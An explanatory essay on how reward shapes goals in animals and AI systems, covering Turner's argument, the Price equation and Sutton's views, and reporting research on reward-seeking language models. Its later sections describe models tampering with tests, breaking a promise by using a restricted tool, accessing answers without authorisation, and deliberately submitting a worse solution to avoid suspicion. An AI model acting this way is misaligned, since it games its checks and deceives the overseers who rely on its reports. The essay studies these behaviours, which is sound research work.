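Researchers who study reward often use examples from both animals and machines. Silver and colleagues used AlphaZero to support a claim about squirrels, and Sripada's argument about responsibility begins with an agent whose reward function could come from a designer or from biology. Machines are convenient examples because their engineers can read the reward function, whereas nobody can read a mouse's. But a machine that learns by the same rule as a mouse can still differ from it in ways that affect the goals it acquires.

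### Where animals and machines differ

Most of the recent evidence comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. They then train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as writing code, a *grader* scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

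| | Mouse | AlphaZero | Language model with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward function | Evolution, perhaps with later additions | Engineers | Engineers, often through automatic tests |
| When reward has its effect | During the action and afterwards | After the game | After the attempt |
| When learning happens | Throughout life | During training | During training, plus some adaptation within a session |
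| Bodily needs | Hunger, thirst, warmth and others | None | None |
| What came before | Evolution | The rules of the game | Imitation of human text |

A written reward function can still have effects that its author didn't intend. For example, a rule that rewards code for passing tests also rewards tampering with the tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes suspicions that many automatically graded tasks were faulty or impossible, and so mainly taught models to cheat. Evolution has no intentions, but what rewards an animal can also differ from what helps it reproduce, as animals' liking for saccharin shows.

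The timing of reward is a less obvious difference. One simple rule for training a network is

θ ← θ + α × r × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the strengths of the network's connections, and π(a|s) is the probability that the network takes action a in state s. ∇ gives the direction of change in θ that would make the action more likely. The reward r and the learning rate α determine how far the training program moves θ in that direction.

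Suppose a cleaning robot is equally likely to pick up litter or ignore it, and picking it up earns a reward of 1. If its network has one adjustable connection and a learning rate of 1, the probability of picking up litter rises from 50% to 62% after one reward and 71% after two. The reward changes the connection, but the network never receives it as an input. Butlin quotes Andy Han's summary, "Models don't see reward". Similarly, a surgeon might strengthen a woman's successful habits while she slept, without ever telling her how she had scored.

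A mouse's reward system affects its current behaviour as well as what it learns. Berridge's rats stopped seeking food when they lost their dopamine, although they had learned the value of food long before. Reward can also affect the current behaviour of some artificial agents, because they receive it as an input. In a method called algorithm distillation, a network can connect past rewards with what it saw and did, and then act differently without any change to its connections.

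A released language model usually keeps the connections it had at the end of training. It can still adapt within a session by using the text in its context window, which is the material it can take into account at one time. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the hope that this window could one day hold six months of job experience.

One test for an acquired want is whether the behaviour persists without reward, but persistence is much weaker evidence of a new reward in a machine than in an animal. The mouse loses interest when cheese stops following the tone because it is still learning. A released model may keep doing something long after anyone has rewarded it because its connections no longer change.

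A language model also has nothing like hunger. A mouse's fifth piece of cheese is worth less to it than the first, but a model can earn the same reward each time it passes a test. Engineers could remove this difference by writing a reward function with setpoints, as Keramati and Gutkin did for their simulated animals.

The most important difference between animals and language models is probably what precedes reinforcement learning. Evolution gives a mouse drives and some innate circuits, but no knowledge of dopamine. A language model trains on text about rewards, exams and cheating before it receives its first reward. Sutton told Patel that animals have no equivalent of this stage, because nature doesn't supply examples of the right action to take. When Patel mentioned school, Sutton called it an exception that shouldn't guide theories of learning, because animals such as squirrels learn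 without it.

### Turner's argument that reward isn't the aim

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning generally doesn't produce reward optimisers, meaning agents that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded. A person who was a reward optimiser would choose the reward signal from eating a pizza over the pizza itself.

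Turner's argument is about how reward changes an agent. Suppose someone goes out for pizza with friends, and the first bite produces a reward signal in her brain. The signal strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it will be fun to see my friends". Hardly any of these thoughts were about reward, so she becomes more inclined to go out for pizza with her friends, but not to seek reward as such.

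In the simpler case of the cleaning robot, a person presses a button to reward the robot for putting litter in a bin, which strengthens whatever processes recognise litter and carry it to the bin. Later the robot discovers that the button causes the reward. It could press the button itself, but it made none of its earlier decisions in order to get reward, so Turner sees no reason why it would want to. A robot that cared about tidiness might also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of tidying, and decide not to. Sripada's agent refuses the pill that would make it prefer grapes for much the same reason.

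One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replied that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only red object in a maze is the one that earns reward, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it.

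In a well-known example of this, researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. It got plenty of reward in training, but its behaviour followed something that had only coincided with reward.

A second objection is based on theorems showing that some learning methods eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. But those theorems require the agent to try everything often enough. Turner pointed out that if they applied to people, the existence of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually lead everyone to go there and take it. Real learners explore far less than the theorems require, and actions they never try can't shape their later behaviour.

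The argument depends on what an agent thinks about early in training. Turner originally compared thoughts about reward with thoughts about the colour of the walls. A robot that tidies a blue room has no particular reason to think "if I put this away, the wall will be blue", so training has no such thought to strengthen. In 2025 Turner accepted that language models are different, because their earlier training on text could lead them to think about reward from the start. Reinforcement learning might then strengthen those thoughts, though only experiments could show whether it does.

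### Are people good evidence about machines?

Human behaviour seems to support Turner's view that learning from reward does not always make reward the learner's aim. People learn from reward signals, yet most care about their children, friends and dogs, and few would choose a life of wireheading.

Turner admitted that people aren't entirely indifferent to reward, guessing that most would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and feel no pleasure. This choice would suggest that people care about their experiences as well as the world, but it wouldn't prove that they want the reward signal, which isn't the same thing as pleasure. Turner expected advanced machines to have a similar mixture of motives, with reward a minor one.

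The comparison with people also assumes that they come to care about others through ordinary learning from reward. Byrnes attributes much of this care to inherited social drives. A machine rewarded for passing software tests has no such drives, so it might never come to care about anyone, even if it had the same learning rule as a person.

People's reward signals are also hard to reach. Most children grow up without cocaine or an electrode in the brain, and by the time they could get a drug, they have other things to lose. Turner recommended treating machines the same way, by keeping the reward button away from them until they can foresee what pressing it would do. But language models often work in the same computer environment as their grader, and some have read the script that would score them. They may therefore be able to reach their reward signal much earlier in their development than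 most people can.

De Font-Reaulx's theory makes people an even less certain guide to artificial agents. If people care about science and love because they treat reward signals as evidence of value, they must be able to receive those signals and question them. A network that never receives its reward as an input can't do this. A nativist who thinks people aim at reward would reject the premise that they care about science and love for their own sake, and would say this devotion is only an indirect way of getting reward.

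Human behaviour is good evidence that learning from reward can produce an agent with aims other than reward, unless those aims are innate, as some nativists hold. But it is poor evidence of how often this will happen in machines that have read about graders and can sometimes tamper with them, so experiments on those machines are more informative.

### A model that sided with its grader

A model whose goal is a high score behaves the same as one whose goal is to help its user, as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes the two goals by changing what a model believes about its grader. It defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards.

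They studied saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one version's documents, the grader rewarded a certain style of code and users preferred the opposite style. The other version's documents reversed this. The measure of reward-seeking was

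gap = rate of the style when the grader wants it − rate when the grader wants the opposite

Telling a model directly about its grader would have been simpler but less reliable, because models can recognise a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that answer. The grader's preferences also had to conflict with the user's, because a model that learned only that its grader liked a style might assume that users liked it too and adopt it to please them.

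The gap generally grew during training. It changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and a fictional European law. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to its grader rather than to authority in general.

In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise. In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

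| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy broke its promise about as often before it had read any documents, so the 87% doesn't show that the documents taught it to lie. Learning that the grader favoured finished tasks changed little, whereas learning that the grader favoured honesty made the late copy keep its promise. The experiment therefore shows that its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward.

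Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose aims they already knew. They trained separate models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the largest gaps favoured the party each model had learned to please. In another model, training to cheat on tests raised the gap for one coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results count against the prediction many readers would draw from Turner's argument, that training would rarely strengthen thoughts about reward, but they are consistent with the mechanism behind it. If reward strengthens whatever thoughts came before it, and a language model already has thoughts about graders, then training should sometimes increase the model's attention to graders.

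The results also don't show that reward was the model's final aim. A model might please its grader because it wants a high score or wants to avoid changes to some other aim, and the measure cannot distinguish between these motives. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* includes a researcher's comment that "we can't tell what it is", referring to what o3 was after late in this kind of training.

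In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 4, 2026), vigji tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo 3 had a different history from o3, so the result doesn't refute the original finding. But it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a language model a reward seeker.

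Reward-seeking can also be confined to certain situations. Astral Codex Ten describes a version of Claude that researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained on the worst tasks they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks, but when a user asked for help with a terrorist plot, it behaved as well as the ordinary version. It helped only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see. This is closer to Turner's view that reward shapes habits of thought than to the idea that a single desire for reward governs all behaviour.

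Developers can apparently also reduce the cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests by the company Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, though several other companies' models cheated in 10% or more. Low rates are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence about a model's motives than about its behaviour, because a model that wanted a high score would also avoid cheating if it expected to lose marks for it.

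### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of why some traits become more common in training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, approach the same question with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form, with reward in place of fitness, it is

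change in a trait's average = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

Cov, the covariance, measures how strongly the trait and reward vary together. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts include thoughts about its grader. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%, and success earns a reward of 1. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 and the average reward is 0.42, so the share of attempts with such thoughts rises by 0.018 / 0.42, or about 4 percentage points, to 14%. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches 20% after a second round and 27% after a third.

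A trait can spread without causing success. A cheerful tone, for example, could spread just because it tends to accompany correct answers, much as a harmless gene can spread by being next to a useful one. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*. Their equation closely matched the changes they measured in language models.

Variety in training tasks matters because most tricks work on only one kind of task. Suppose developers run 1,000 rounds of training. If they use one kind of task throughout, a trick for that task and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards can both get 1,000 rounds of practice. If they split the rounds evenly among 100 kinds of task, each trick gets only 10, but the general habit may still get 1,000.

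This weakens Turner's reply about selection. In one maze, selecting for reward may be no different from selecting for red objects. Across thousands of different tasks, the objects that earn reward vary, and what they have in common is that they earn it. Turner acknowledged that a broad range of tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward in this way, but argued that it would also strengthen agents that simply did each task.

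Checking one's work and reading instructions carefully help on every task, as reward-seeking does, and a developer would want those habits to spread. Thinking about the grader spreads faster than these habits only if it adds to the model's success, for instance because the grader has flaws to exploit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that if reward-seeking is plausible, so are several similar motives. For example, a model that wanted its present habits to survive training would also try to score well.

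Redwood Research uses a broader rule, under which training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes the pattern to be selected, adjusted for how likely the pattern was at the start. This rule covers both Turner's cleaning robot and o3. A language model starts with many thoughts about reward, but the robot starts with almost none, so even with a large advantage, training would have few such thoughts to reinforce.

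### Do language models have goals?

Sutton told Patel in 2025 that large language models have no goals. He argued that they imitate what people say and get no signal in ordinary conversation about whether an answer is right. Patel suggested that predicting the next piece of text was a goal. Sutton replied that a goal has to involve changing the world, and predicting text does not change it. He accepts McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so he concluded that a system without goals is merely behaving.

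This is a reasonable description of a model that has only learned to predict text. It fits much less well once developers add reinforcement learning, because by Sutton's own standard there is then a right thing to do, which is whatever earns reward. Patel raised the case of models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such a model could have the goal of finding a proof, but thought mathematics was a special case because it is mostly calculation, whereas an agent has to discover how the physical world responds to its actions.

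Models have since pursued goals outside mathematics by gathering information about their surroundings. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests it would face later. Both models took steps that made sense only as means to a later result.

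The models probably got the idea of cheating from human writing, which is full of people who cheat. But imitation doesn't explain why o3's sensitivity to its grader grew during reinforcement learning while its sensitivity to other authorities changed little. Anthropic also found internal signals in Claude Fable 5 that distinguished environments by how easy they were to exploit. When researchers altered the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

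Some of these models therefore do have goals, at least while working on a task, so Sutton's claim no longer holds for them. His complaint about learning has held up better. He said that a language model isn't truly surprised when events contradict it, because it doesn't change as a result. A model can now notice a failed approach and try another, as Patel pointed out, but a released model usually starts its next session with the same connections as before.

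### Could a reward feel good to a machine?

Butlin also applies the conditions for valence to machines. Setting aside whether any are conscious, Butlin asks whether they have states that evaluate something, motivate behaviour and perhaps feed into further thinking.

The first case is a network that processes its input in a single pass and is trained with a reward it never receives as input. The training program uses the reward only after the network has finished processing the input, so the reward can't affect how the network evaluates that input. Butlin concludes that the reward produces no valenced experience of the input. This conclusion assumes that any experience would have to occur during the pass. It also doesn't cover systems, such as those trained by algorithm distillation, that take in their rewards and use them.

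AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, offers a better candidate for valence. One of its networks estimates how good a possible future position would be, and this estimate affects which move the program makes. Butlin counts the estimate as a candidate because it represents an imagined state as good or bad and influences a further decision, much as a person might imagine a holiday with pleasure before booking it. The estimate needs no reward signal or learning while the program plays.

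The third case is a deep Q-network, a type of program that can learn to play video games by estimating the value of each available action. These estimates look as evaluative as AlphaGo's, but they come at the end of the process and lead straight to an action. Butlin compares them to feelings of motivation, which don't count as valence under the conditions. Without the uncertain requirement about further thinking, the estimates might qualify.

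Some people would rule out all three cases because a machine has no life to maintain, so nothing can be good or bad for it. Butlin replies that animals also have valenced experiences about external events, such as those connected with reproduction, and that a non-living system could copy the internal processes involved. This reply assumes that conscious experience depends only on what happens inside a system. Someone who thinks feelings require a living body would reject that assumption, and the homeostatic view offers some support for their position but doesn't prove it.

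Language models also have internal states that seem to represent things as good or bad, and these states affect which tasks the models choose and whether they detect errors. Butlin thinks the states come more from modelling a character than from reinforcement learning. If so, human writing contributes more than the reward signal to the part of a language model most likely to meet the conditions.

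### What carries over in each direction

Experiments on animals are a sound guide to what a learning rule can do. A prediction error can pass value back from cheese to a tone in a mouse, and from a win to an early move in a game-playing program, because the mathematics doesn't depend on what the learner is made of. We can also infer from people that an agent may learn from reward and end up pursuing something else, provided that people do this. The agent that was trained to reach a coin but learned to run to the right supports the same conclusion without relying on any theory of human motives.

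Inferring what a machine will want from what people want is much riskier. Rewarding a model for kind answers might make it care about people, make it care about its score, or only give it a habit of writing kindly. A child's kindness may draw on inherited social drives that the model lacks. The fact that an injury hurts a child also doesn't show that a penalty in training hurts a machine, since the penalty may never reach the network while it is running.

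AlphaZero is good evidence that an agent can learn many abilities without a separate reward for each. It is not evidence that an animal's reward function stays fixed, because engineers kept AlphaZero's fixed, which nobody could do for an animal. Models that seek their grader's approval are equally weak evidence that people secretly seek reward signals. The models had already learned about graders from text before reinforcement learning began, whereas people learned from dopamine for thousands of years without knowing it existed.

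The method used on o3 may be more useful for studying people than the result is. Psychologists could tell one group of volunteers that a computer's score rewards quick answers but the person who will use the answers needs careful ones, and tell a second group the reverse. The difference in speed between the groups would show how far people put the score ahead of the user's needs. Repeating the test after weeks of scored practice would show whether training had made them do so more. Volunteers might follow the score for money or approval, so this experiment, like the one on o3, could show that they had come to watch for reward, but not that they wanted it for its own sake.
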